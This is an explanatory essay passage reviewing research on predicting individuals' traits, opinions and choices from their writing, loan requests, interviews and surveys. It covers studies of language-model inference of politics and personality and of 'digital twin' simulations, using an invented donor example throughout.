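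The study is also limited as evidence about forecasting. Its patients were 76% women and 71% Black, and all had sought care from one health system, so the same words might predict little in other populations. The baseline used only age, sex and race, which made it easy to beat, and a doctor would know much more. The models used past posts and past diagnoses, so some posts may have been written after the diagnosis and described its effects.

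More importantly for predicting Dana's donation, a diagnosis is an outcome, and Dana can't choose whether to have diabetes the way she can choose whether to pay the shelter. Pregnancy and alcohol abuse do involve choices, but the medical record contains a doctor's findings rather than the patient's decisions. The study shows that ordinary posts contain information about people's lives that they didn't set out to give, but it doesn't show that the same posts would reveal what people will do when asked for money.

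### What loan requests give away

Repaying a loan is closer to a choice, although people who lose their jobs may be unable to repay. On the American website Prosper, borrowers asked strangers for loans and could explain in their own words why they needed the money. Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, compared what borrowers wrote with whether they repaid. They had more than 120,000 requests from 2007 and 2008, according to the University of Delaware, but could study repayment only for the roughly 19,446 that were funded. Lenders had turned down the rest, some perhaps because of what the borrowers wrote.

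Borrowers who defaulted were more likely to write about family, God and hardship, to plead for help, and to use words about the near future. In *Everybody Lies* (2017), Seth Stephens-Davidowitz reports from the same research that phrases such as "lower interest rate" and "after-tax" were typical of people who repaid, while "promise" and "will pay" were typical of people who didn't. A lender should therefore have been worried by "I promise I will pay you back", even though it sounds reassuring. Borrowers with a steady income may feel less need to promise, so a promise signals a weak position even when the borrower means it.

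This is the clearest case in which people's wording unintentionally signaled the opposite of what they declared. In a statement from Columbia Business School, Netzer called the unintended signal "involuntary sweat in the words". The text alone predicted repayment about as well as the borrowers' credit grades, demographics and other financial measures did.

The gain from adding the text to the financial data was much smaller. *NLP and Text Data in Credit*, an online guide to the research, puts it at 0.01 to 0.02 on the AUC. If a lender took 100 pairs of borrowers, each with one who would default and one who wouldn't, the text would help rank one or two more pairs correctly. These findings are compatible because the text and the financial data overlap. A borrower who writes about unpaid hospital bills often has a poor credit score too, so a lender who has seen the score learns less from the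 text. A gain of this size can still be worth money to a company that makes thousands of loans, but it would rarely change a forecast about one borrower.

Later studies differ on whether text improves predictions of default based on other data. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) used BERT, an early language model from Google, to give each borrower on another lending site a risk score based on the borrower's description of the loan. Adding this score to the other information available when the loan was granted improved predictions of default. *The value of text for small business default prediction* examined 60,000 assessments written by loan officers and found that the text predicted default surprisingly well by itself but did not improve predictions based on traditional data. The loan officers were probably describing many of the same facts that appeared in that data. Borrowers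 writing about themselves have more chance to include something the lender doesn't know.

People can pick up some of these signals too. The guide also describes a study by Iyer and colleagues in which Prosper's lenders predicted default significantly better than the credit grade alone did, mostly by using softer information such as the text and the borrower's photograph.

Signals like these become less reliable when people learn that someone is using them. Prosper's borrowers in 2007 had no reason to avoid the word "promise", but a borrower who has read about the research can leave it out, and an AI model can now rewrite the whole request in the style of someone who repays. Using these signals can also be unfair. American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* points out that a phrase linked to default may also be more common in a particular ethnic group,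 so a lender who uses it could face a charge of discrimination. Religious language was linked to both default and diabetes, and penalising it would hurt many devout people who always pay their debts.

Dana's past donations would be the shelter's equivalent of the credit record. If the shelter has a record of them, the remark about payday may improve its forecast only slightly. The remark is more useful if Dana has never given before, but the shelter would first need to know how often people who write such things go on to donate.

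## What language models can infer from a person's writing

The shelter could find out what a remark about payday implies by comparing thousands of supporters' posts with their gifts, but a small charity doesn't have that data. It can use a large language model instead. The model has already learned which words tend to go with which kinds of people, so anyone can give it Dana's posts and ask what she is like.

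Earlier programs mostly counted words. Some measured how often people used words from lists that psychologists had drawn up, such as words for negative emotions. Topic models, like the one used in the study of Facebook posts and medical records, derived groups of words from the text itself. *Latent human traits in the language of social media* (Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues, 2018) derived the traits from the text too, condensing the vocabulary of 49,139 Facebook users into five factors. These factors were often better than a personality questionnaire at predicting things like income and which pages people liked. But to predict anything with these methods, researchers needed many people for whom they already had both the writing and the outcome they wanted to predict.

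### From posts to a prediction

To use a language model instead, someone first has to collect Dana's posts, which can be very easy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave web-browsing models just a Twitter username and asked for the user's age, gender, social class and politics. The answers were moderately to highly accurate when compared with what 1,384 survey participants had reported about themselves. For dummy accounts with little activity, the models relied on names and profile pictures to guess gender and politics. So if Dana had posted very little, a model might base a confident description of her mostly on her first name.

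Next, a researcher must choose what the model will read, because Dana may have written more than fits in a prompt, the text a model receives along with a question. The researcher can summarise her posts, take the latest ones, or search for those closest in meaning to the question. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using old interviews with 100 public figures. Ten relevant passages produced answers slightly closer to what the person had said than 100 random passages did. However, 1,000 passages in date order led to fewer contradictions of known facts than 100 relevant ones. A search for relevant posts can leave out some that matter. It would find Dana's posts about dogs but miss the one about her car breaking down, even if the repair bill is the reason she won't donate.

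The chosen posts usually go into the prompt with an instruction to answer as their author. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on Dana's writing. When Li and colleagues tried this, the model captured how people spoke but was less consistent with the facts about them than models given the interviews in the prompt.

Finally, the researcher asks for a trait, an opinion or Dana's next reply, and scores the answer against something the model hasn't seen. A common method is to give the model a person's older posts and test it on newer ones. What the score measures also depends on where the "right" answers come from. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had models infer the occupations of 383 Twitter users from 50 tweets each. The researchers had labelled the occupations themselves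 by reading the users' profiles and tweets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their labels 78% of the time when it chose among 18 broad groups and 62% of the time with 38 narrower ones. These scores show how well the model agreed with human readers, so if a user convincingly pretended to be a surgeon, the answer "surgeon" would be marked correct.

### Guessing someone's politics

Political allegiance is one of the easier things to infer, even from posts about something else. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who called themselves Republicans or Democrats. They also studied 1,992 Reddit users, whom they labelled by their activity in a conservative or a Democratic community. They gave each person's texts one at a time to OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which predicted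 the person's party and rated the confidence of the prediction from 1 to 5. A text was one argument on Debate.org, or everything the person had written in one Reddit community.

The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses members of a group or wrongly includes others. GPT-4o scored 0.606 from a single Reddit text on a non-political topic, not much better than the score of about 0.5 expected from random guessing. Taking a majority vote among the model's most confident guesses about each user raised the score to 0.799. On Debate.org, the same method raised it from 0.619 to 0.685.

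Pooling texts works for the same reason that adding up many acts does. If a model is right about 60% of texts and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 75% of the time over 11 texts and 85% of the time over 25. The Reddit users averaged about 23 texts each and the Debate.org users about six, which probably explains part of the difference in gains. But the model's mistakes about one person are not independent. If a Republican writes like a typical Democrat, the model will repeatedly misclassify their posts, and more posts will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

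Some subjects reveal more about the writer than others. On Debate.org, arguments about religion scored 0.742, almost as high as arguments about politics at 0.750, while arguments about sport, music and fashion revealed much less. The informative words included names that have become politicised, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. GPT-4o did better than most of the conventional programs that Lee and colleagues trained for the task.

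Everyone in the study was a Republican or a Democrat, though, so the model never had to recognise someone in between, which human readers of tweets almost never managed. The Reddit users were probably also unusually typical partisans, because Lee and colleagues picked people whose comments fellow members had upvoted. Knowing someone's party may be nearly all a forecaster needs in a presidential election, but it would help much less in deciding which animal lovers to ask for $20.

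### Filling in a personality questionnaire

Personality is harder to infer, and a model, like a human judge, can look accurate just by describing an average person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) studied 125 Facebook users who had completed a personality questionnaire and written an average of 867 words each. Four models (GPT-4 and three much smaller ones) read each user's posts and answered a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five broad traits and compared them with the user's real scores. To test whether the models were just describing an average person, they also had them answer the questionnaire without any posts.

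For openness, a trait that includes curiosity and a taste for new ideas, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average with the posts and 0.58 without them, so the posts seem to have helped. Random draws from the scores of a large internet sample were off by 0.68. But the small model Gemma was off by only 0.47 without any posts. These users were an open group, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so rating everybody as fairly open gives a small average error.

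The problem shows up when the users are divided by their real openness:

| Users' real openness | GPT-4's average error with posts |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

GPT-4 did worst on the people who differed most from the rest of this group. A forecaster using it to find customers who dislike novelty would misjudge them. For the lowest quarter, the random draws did better than GPT-4.

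Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing at random from that curve produces an average error about 1.4 times as large as always guessing the mean. A model can therefore beat random draws by giving everyone a score near the mean.

GPT-4's answers for agreeableness improved when it had the posts, especially for the least agreeable quarter of users. But no model improved across all five traits, and adding more of a user's text didn't reliably reduce the error. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a person's real trait scores instead of posts. GPT-4 was better than the other models at turning these scores into consistent questionnaire answers. Its main difficulty with the posts therefore seems to have been inferring the person's traits, rather than answering consistently with traits it already knew.

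Di Cursi and colleagues did not report correlations, so their results don't show how well the models ranked people by openness. In the earlier study of Facebook profiles, human strangers could rank people this way to some extent. A newer model given more than a few pages of text per person might also do better.

### Sounding like someone

Language models are good at recognising and imitating how a person writes, although some of this success comes from the person's topics rather than their style. In one test by Davoudi and colleagues, GPT-4 received 20 of a user's older tweets and then had to separate 20 newer ones from 20 tweets by other people. Its F1 score was about 0.94 when the other people's tweets were chosen at random, but about 0.80 when they were on similar topics.

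The researchers also had four models write tweets in the style of each participant, who then rated how likely they would be to write them. The study dropped seven of its 19 participants because they had failed to rate their own real tweets as probably theirs. The other 12 rated 60 imitations from each model, and accepted between 39 and 44 of the 60 as probably or definitely something they would write. Nobody rated tweets written in someone else's style, so it is unclear how many of the accepted imitations were tweets that almost anyone could have written, such as a cheerful remark about the weekend.

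*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test using real replies. Each of 2,000 questions gave the model a Chinese microblog user's past posts, a new post by someone else, and four possible replies. One was the user's own reply, and the others were other people's replies to similar posts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the user's reply 53.9% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 46.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The task is hard for people too, as three human experts averaged 64% on a sample of 50 questions, where GPT-5 got 60%.

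These scores may be higher than they would be for ordinary replies. Du and colleagues started with 8,045 questions and, after other checks, kept those in which the real reply stood out most clearly as similar to the person's earlier posts. This selection favours people who repeat themselves and removes many cases in which someone said something unexpected.

When the models had to write the reply themselves, they did worse. Another model tried to match each reply to the right option and succeeded for only 38.7% of GPT-5's replies, the best result on the microblog posts. The benchmark also covers private messages and characters from novels, and breaks the task down into separate abilities. Across all three kinds of material, the models were best at a person's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at tone and at remembering personal details. Choices often depend on personal details, so a reply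 that praises the shelter in Dana's favourite phrases but overlooks her broken-down car would be a poor prediction of her choice, even though it sounds like her.

### Why a good likeness can still predict badly

In an invented example, a town votes on a small property tax to pay for a new animal shelter. A model reads the posts of six residents, infers each person's party and writes a post about the tax in each person's style. It then predicts that the Democrats will vote yes and the Republicans no, because most members of each party in the town vote that way on taxes.

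| Resident | Party the model infers | Real party | Friends fooled by the imitation | Predicted vote | Real vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Democrat | Democrat | 8 of 10 | Yes | No |
| Eli | Democrat | Democrat | 7 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Fay | Democrat | Democrat | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gus | Republican | Republican | 8 of 10 | No | No |
| Hana | Republican | Republican | 7 of 10 | No | Yes |
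| Ivan | Republican | Republican | 9 of 10 | No | No |

The model identifies everyone's party correctly, and most friends can't tell its posts from the real ones. It also predicts four of the six votes correctly, compared with three for predicting the same vote for everyone, but all four correct predictions come from party. It is wrong about Dana, who votes no because she expects her landlord to pass on the tax, and Hana, who votes yes because her dog came from the shelter. They are the only two people for whom knowing the individual would have improved on knowing the party.

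Better imitation wouldn't fix this. Dana's friends may find "Vote yes for the dogs!" convincing because it is what she would post, however she votes. Reading more of her posts about dogs or politics wouldn't help either. To predict her vote, the model would have to find a clue about her rent and give it more weight than everything that makes her look like a typical Democrat.

In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) used data from 5,775 Debate.org users to test whether a person's own statements help predict their views beyond what their demographics reveal. Nine fairly small models predicted which side each person took in their most recent debates, given the person's demographics, earlier positions, both, or neither. The researchers removed earlier positions that closely resembled the one being predicted, so the models couldn't simply copy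 an answer. The table gives average F1 scores, converted to the same 0 to 1 scale as before.

| What the models received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.505 |
| Demographics | 0.560 |
| Earlier positions | 0.565 |
| Both | 0.578 |

Even the best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, averaged only 0.635 with both demographics and earlier positions, though the value of each varied by subject. In politics and religion, earlier positions added little to demographics, no doubt partly because the demographics included people's own descriptions of their political and religious views. In sport and entertainment, earlier positions helped but demographics hardly did. A model can infer a good deal about someone's view of taxes from their party, but very little about their favourite team, so it has to learn that from the person. Giving to an animal shelter is probably more like sport and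 entertainment, so Dana's own history should matter more than her demographic group.

### The missing test on real choices

No published study seems to have used a current language model to predict people's real choices from their public posts and then checked the predictions against a record of what those people did. None seems to have compared posts with interviews for the same people, either. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that adding interviews to demographic data improved predictions of how consumers would respond to marketing, but it did not test posts.

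The closest study of public posts, *Talking to Digital Twins* (Bowles, Duch and Sorescu, 2026), followed 81 people who recommend stocks on X. On most days between December 2025 and March 2026, a model read each person's profile and recent posts and answered questions about large American companies as that person. When someone publicly recommended buying or selling a stock, the model's answer for the same day agreed 91.5% of the time, counting only answers that were clear and not too speculative.

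That figure probably overstates how well the model can predict a particular person's recommendations. If most public recommendations are to buy, a model that leans towards buying will match most of them even with little information about each person. A better test is whether the model gives higher scores to the stocks people recommend buying than to those they recommend selling. On that test the model's AUC, the ranking measure used for the medical predictions, was 0.776. Some of that performance could come from information about which stocks were popular with everybody. The model also had access to recent posts, so it may sometimes have repeated a recommendation the person had just made.

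Bowles and colleagues looked at the five trading days before someone's first recommendation of a stock. The model already leaned in the right direction by an average of 5.3 points out of a possible 50, compared with 2.6 points for other stocks on the same accounts, so it showed a small amount of foresight. The simulated people also had distinct views. After the researchers removed each day's average answers about the economy and markets, they could match a set of answers to the right account 10.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% by chance. This doesn't show that each simulation is faithful to the real person.

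Even a perfect score here would only show that a model can predict one public statement from others. Bowles and colleagues say their method doesn't reveal what people privately believe or which stocks they own. Someone could tell their followers to buy a stock while selling their own shares.

*Words or Deeds* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked predictions against actual choices, but used private conversations instead of public posts. Forty-two students played a game with AI agents in which each side could cooperate or try to profit from the other's cooperation. The students could chat with the agent before each choice. Eight language models read the transcripts and predicted what each student had done. The models' AUC was 0.70 with the conversations alone and 0.80 with the record of earlier choices. Adding the conversations to that record did not detectably improve the predictions.

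The models relied too heavily on what the students said they would do. Nearly all such statements promised cooperation, and students broke more than a quarter of those promises. Adding the latest conversation to the earlier choices in that game raised the models' accuracy from 76% to 95% in the rounds where students kept their word, but lowered it from 65% to 17% in the rounds where they broke it. The models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so a stronger model might give promises less weight. The students were also playing for points in short games, and Dana has less reason to mislead her readers than a player has to mislead an opponent. But if she posts that she is setting up a payment of $20 a month on Friday, a model may well treat it as certain, so the shelter would be wiser to wait until Saturday and check its account.

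## Simulating individuals from interviews and surveys

Dana rarely posts about her rent or her debts, but she would probably talk about them if an interviewer asked. Language models given a person's interview or questionnaire answers can predict that person's answers to other survey questions fairly well. So far, though, this material has barely improved their predictions of what people do with real money.

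### A two-hour interview

Park and colleagues first published the best-known study of this kind in 2024 and revised it heavily in November 2026. Three of them have since founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, though they collected the data before founding it.

In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer asked 99 scripted questions from the American Voices Project, a sociological project, and an average of about 82 follow-up questions. Participants told their life stories and described their health, work, religion, politics and finances, including their biggest expenses in the past month, their debts, and how they would find $400 in an emergency.

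Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, took part in five experiments and played five games for money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

For each person, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one of five kinds of information and told it to answer as that person. When the information included survey answers, they removed the answer the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 of the 177 GSS questions because the interviewer had asked nearly the same thing. The table shows how often the model chose the same option as the person on the remaining 150 questions.

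| Source of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Commonest-answer guess | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Model given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographics (age, gender, race, party and political ideology) were hardly more useful than guessing the most common answer. With both the interview and the survey answers, the model covered 13.5 of the 20.2 points, or about two thirds, between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested.

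The 2024 version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a headline accuracy of 85%. That figure is the model's score divided by retest consistency, a calculation that raises any method's score. On the 150 questions now counted, GPT-4o with the interviews matched 65.6% of answers. This is only about 31% of the way from guessing the most common answer to the retest score, whereas Opus 5.5 gets halfway with the same interviews. Given only demographics, GPT-4o matched 56.2% of answers, fewer than it would have matched by always giving the most common answer.

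Conventional statistics can do as well as the language model when enough other people have answered the question. A program that learned from about 840 other participants' answers to each question, and also used the person's own answers to the rest of the survey, scored 72.6%. With 200 other participants, it scored 69.8%, about the same as Opus 5.5 with an interview. Unlike the program, the language model doesn't need anyone else's answers, so it can attempt a question that nobody has answered before.

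### What the model finds in a transcript

Some of the model's success comes from answers that participants had already stated or implied in their interviews. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and mark which GSS answers they contained. People had directly stated 10.5% of their answers, and the model could reasonably infer another 31%. For instance, one participant mentioned having "been on disability for about 17 years", which almost certainly answers a question about whether that person has a supervisor at work.

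The interviews stated or implied about 70% of the answers about facts, behaviour and people's descriptions of themselves, but only about a quarter of the answers about politics and morality. Where the transcript offered no clear basis for an answer, the model still did 5 points better with the interview than with demographics. Park and colleagues can't fully explain this gain.

What people said seems to have mattered much more than how they said it. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%, and randomly deleting 80% of each transcript lowered it to 67.1%. A 20- or 30-minute interview might therefore be nearly as useful as a two-hour one, although a random fifth of a long conversation covers more subjects than its first 24 minutes would.

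The model predicted only people's answers here. Some GSS questions are about behaviour, such as whether the person voted in 2016, but nobody compared the answers with voter records. A correct prediction means that the model gave the same answer as the person, and that answer may not match what the person did.

### Five games for real money

The five games were the part of the study in which people's choices had consequences for them. Participants knew that the researchers would pay out one game, chosen at random, and that it could earn them up to $10, which was small compared with the $60 they received for the first session.

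| Game | What the player decides | What earns the player most |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | How much of $5 to give another participant | Giving nothing |
| Trust game, first player | How much of $3 to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount | Sending nothing, unless the partner will return more than a third of what arrives |
| Trust game, second player | How much of the tripled money to return | Returning nothing |
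| Public goods game | How much of $4 to put into a pot, which the researchers double and split equally among four players | Contributing nothing |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect | Defecting |

In the public goods game, each dollar that a player contributes becomes two, and the player gets 50 cents of that back. Contributing a dollar therefore costs the player 50 cents, even though the group as a whole gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $8 and the other player earns $2. Defecting therefore earns a player $2 more whatever the other player does.

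Park and colleagues put the choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so giving away $2 of the $5 counts as 0.4. Predicting that everyone makes the average choice in each game produces an average error of 0.28. The table compares the simulations on average error and on two correlations.

| What the model received | Average error | Correlation across one person's five games | Across-person correlation within each game |
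|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Short self-description | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Survey answers | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Interview | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| The person's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Richer information didn't reduce the error, and no simulation was clearly better than predicting the average. Predicting the most common choice for everyone can give a lower error than predicting the average. If 70 of 100 players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average error of 0.42, while predicting that everyone cooperates gives 0.30. This may be why a smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers and choices reduced the error to 0.24 while giving nearly everyone the same answer.

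The two correlations rank the methods in almost opposite orders. Park and colleagues' main figures are in the middle column. A model can score well on these by predicting the typical pattern for everybody, as with Ana, Ben and Cleo in the invented table about the shelter, so figures around 0.5 don't show that it can distinguish a generous player from a selfish one.

The last column does test this, and the paper's supplement reports the results separately for each game. The interviews and surveys help slightly, but the correlations are still very small. In the dictator game, predictions from the interview-based simulation correlate 0.13 with players' choices. If choices and predictions follow bell curves, a forecaster using the simulation to pick the more generous of two players would be right about 54% of the time. A forecaster using the players' own choices in the other session, which correlate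 0.45, would be right about 65% of the time.

A likely reason for the poor predictions is that the interviews contained almost nothing relevant to the games. No participant said how they would play any of them, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases (1% for the prisoner's dilemma). Inconsistent play can't be the main reason, because correcting for inconsistency on both sides only raises the average correlation for the interviews from 0.11 to 0.19.

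The dictator game is the part of the study most like the shelter's request, because one person decides whether to give up money to benefit someone else. But Dana would be giving her own money to dogs she knows, rather than the researchers' money to a stranger. Even with a good prediction of how she would play, the shelter might not learn much about whether she would donate.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

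Interviews are expensive, and a questionnaire can collect hundreds of facts about a person in the same time. Researchers led by Olivier Toubia of Columbia University used questionnaires to build Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Each participant spent about two and a half hours answering them over four sessions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning, economic preferences, well-known experiments on bias, and prices. In the first test, simulations built from these answers were 72% accurate on answers the researchers had held back, or 88% of participants' retest consistency. The researchers didn't compare them with simulations given only demographics in that test.

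Peng and colleagues made the comparison in a 2026 *Science Advances* paper. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects including privacy, politics, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant. The accuracy score gives credit for near misses.

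| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. They did improve the correlation, but not by much in practical terms. If answers follow bell curves, the full simulation would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics. (The model that knew nothing about the person still scored 0.080 because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

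The simulations did better than average on some questions. For ratings of how little control people felt they had, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full set of answers. Personality tests probably contain a lot of information about such feelings. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer makes a person look better than another. The simulations tended to give the more flattering answer, which is a problem for predicting donations.

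Peng and colleagues also found that the full simulations' answers were closer to those of simulations given only demographics (an average difference of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the real people (0.252). In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the full simulations' answers varied less from person to person than the real answers did. The full simulations were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views.

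These outcomes are also mainly people's answers, such as how willing they said they were to share an article or how likely they said they were to apply for a job. Nobody had to share the article or apply, so even a perfect simulation would have reproduced any hypothetical bias in the answers.

### Why the two teams reached different conclusions

Park and colleagues concluded that rich information greatly improves simulations of individuals, and Peng and colleagues concluded that it barely does. The difference in models doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, although Opus 5.5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4.1. In Park and colleagues' data, the interview and survey together added 12.1 percentage points to the demographic score with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Opus 5.5, even though the newer model improved both scores. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and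 the highest correlation they got was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down.

The difference also doesn't seem to come from using interviews instead of questionnaires, because Park and colleagues' simulations did equally well with either. But Park and colleagues' baseline contained five demographic facts, while Peng and colleagues' contained 14, including income, religion, marital status and how often the person attended religious services. Peng and colleagues' baseline therefore already included some of what an interviewer would have found out, which left less for the other answers to add.

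The studies also measure accuracy differently. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on the GSS, where random answers score 35%. Peng and colleagues gave credit for near misses, so random answers score 63%, which leaves a narrower range for useful predictions. Peng and colleagues also objected that the high correlations in the 2024 version compared one person's answers across questions. This matters a lot for personality, where Park and colleagues' correlation using the interviews is 0.83 within each person's five traits but only 0.56 across people.

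On the GSS, however, the difference remains when the measure changes. For questions with ordered answers, such as "agree" to "disagree", the interview and survey simulations have an across-person correlation of 0.64. Park and colleagues used a method meant to estimate the opinions behind people's chosen answers, which gives a somewhat higher figure than an ordinary correlation. Even so, 0.64 is more than three times Peng and colleagues' average.

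That leaves the closeness of the questions to the information the model received, which I would expect to matter most on the evidence here.

Park and colleagues predicted each GSS answer from the same person's other GSS answers, so the model could use someone's view of sex between teenagers to predict their view of sex before marriage. Opus 5.5 classified 55% of the answers the model had to predict as stated or implied by the other answers. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new material.

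Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, used the same measures as Peng and colleagues but kept the questions close to the inputs. They simulated 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed the same people for decades, and predicted their answers to 183 held-out questions. The best across-person correlation was 0.590, compared with 0.197 for Peng and colleagues. Closeness may not explain the whole difference, because the people and topics also differed. A stronger model is unlikely to explain it, since Kinzinger and Hartmann used models that anyone can download.

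Seen this way, the two teams' results are fairly consistent. Park and colleagues' games also had little to do with anything in the interviews, and the correlation across people for those games was only 0.11. A shelter that wanted to predict donations would probably learn more from a few questions about giving than from a two-hour interview about a supporter's life.

### Interviews about windows and doors

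An interview on the right general subject can still miss what a person will respond to. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, researchers asked American homeowners about buying windows and doors and about one company that makes them. An AI interviewer asked 139 people follow-up questions, and another 154 recorded answers to fixed questions. Everyone then rated two of the company's mailshots and two of its commercials, and ranked some advertising claims. The interviews hadn't covered any of these.

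A model from Google's Gemini family predicted the ratings. Its accuracy rose from 0.726 with demographics to 0.742 with the fixed interviews, and from 0.731 with demographics to 0.743 with the AI interviewer. Some of this small gain may come from four short questionnaires about people's consumer habits, which the model received along with the interview. People who got follow-up questions spoke over 50% more words, but their simulations were no more accurate.

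A single relevant answer helped more than the whole interview. Accuracy rose from 0.743 to 0.787 when the model was also given a person's rating of one commercial, with their explanation, before predicting their rating of the other, and likewise for the mailshots. Some people rate everything highly, and one rating may be enough to reveal that. The extra answer didn't clearly improve predictions of how people ranked claims, where knowing that someone gives high ratings doesn't help. Even when the model was given the person's explanation of the rating it had to predict, accuracy reached only 0.815.

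The study measured opinions of advertisements, not purchases. A company could use such simulations to decide which commercial to drop, but would still not know whether people who like the remaining one spend more.

### Excess rationality

Simulated people tend to be more rational than real ones. In Park and colleagues' games, the simulated players' choices were closer than real players' choices to the ones that earn the most money. The interviews and surveys roughly halved seven other distortions, including the tendency to make people too alike, but left this one unchanged. Training the smaller model on other participants' choices overcorrected it, making the simulated players too generous.

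Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. They propose asking people to divide imaginary sums between themselves and others, or adding records of past behaviour. This is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the interviewer never asked about anything like the games. Asking participants how they would split $5 with a stranger would help to separate the two explanations. If the answers predicted the paid choices well, the interviews had covered the wrong subjects; if not, the problem would be that people choose differently from how they say they would when the money is real.

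Peng and colleagues found another kind of excess rationality. On questions with a correct answer, the simulations were right almost every time. They were also more likely than people to take into account what a site would recommend next when choosing what to watch online. They didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a poor option makes a similar but better one more popular.

People often stick with whichever option a form has already selected for them. The simulations showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. The model probably reproduced the classic experiment's published result from its training data. A researcher who tests simulations only on famous experiments could easily mistake this for an ability to predict human biases.

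In the study of windows and doors, the simulations' explanations for their ratings were also more analytical than people's. On a scale from 0 (gut reaction) to 4 (careful analysis), people's comments on the mailshots averaged 1.31 and the simulations' averaged 2.18. But this difference accounted for only a modest part of the gap between people's reasoning and the simulations'.

A simulation can show too much knowledge without showing too much selfishness. Peng and colleagues' simulations expressed more willingness than real people to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more trust in others. Those answers cost nothing, while the games involved choices about money. A simulation of Dana might therefore praise the shelter more warmly than she does and still predict, for the wrong reasons, that she won't give it $20.

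### Replacing people in an experiment

Researchers who only want to know how people respond on average may not need each simulation to resemble the right person. Park and colleagues found some support for using simulations this way. Across their five experiments, the simulations given interviews and surveys distinguished large effects from small ones well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, though five experiments are too few to be sure. But the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. A researcher who used the interview simulations to plan the four experiments with clear effects would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition, when detecting the real effects would require 21 to 145.

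In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a stricter test. Suppose that the shelter wants 1,000 supporters for an experiment on its letters but can recruit only 900. Could simulations of other supporters make up for the missing 100? They can if they contain enough information about who answers higher or lower than others who received the same letter. With unlimited simulations, the correlation ρ between simulated and real answers within each group has to satisfy

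$$\rho^2>1-\frac{900}{1000}=0.10,\quad\text{so}\quad\rho>0.32$$

Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation for 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500, using simulations released by the dataset's creators. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. Even the highest correlation would reduce the number of participants needed by at most 7%. The researchers also tried to replace the missing tenth of participants in 500 random trials of each experiment, and failed every time.

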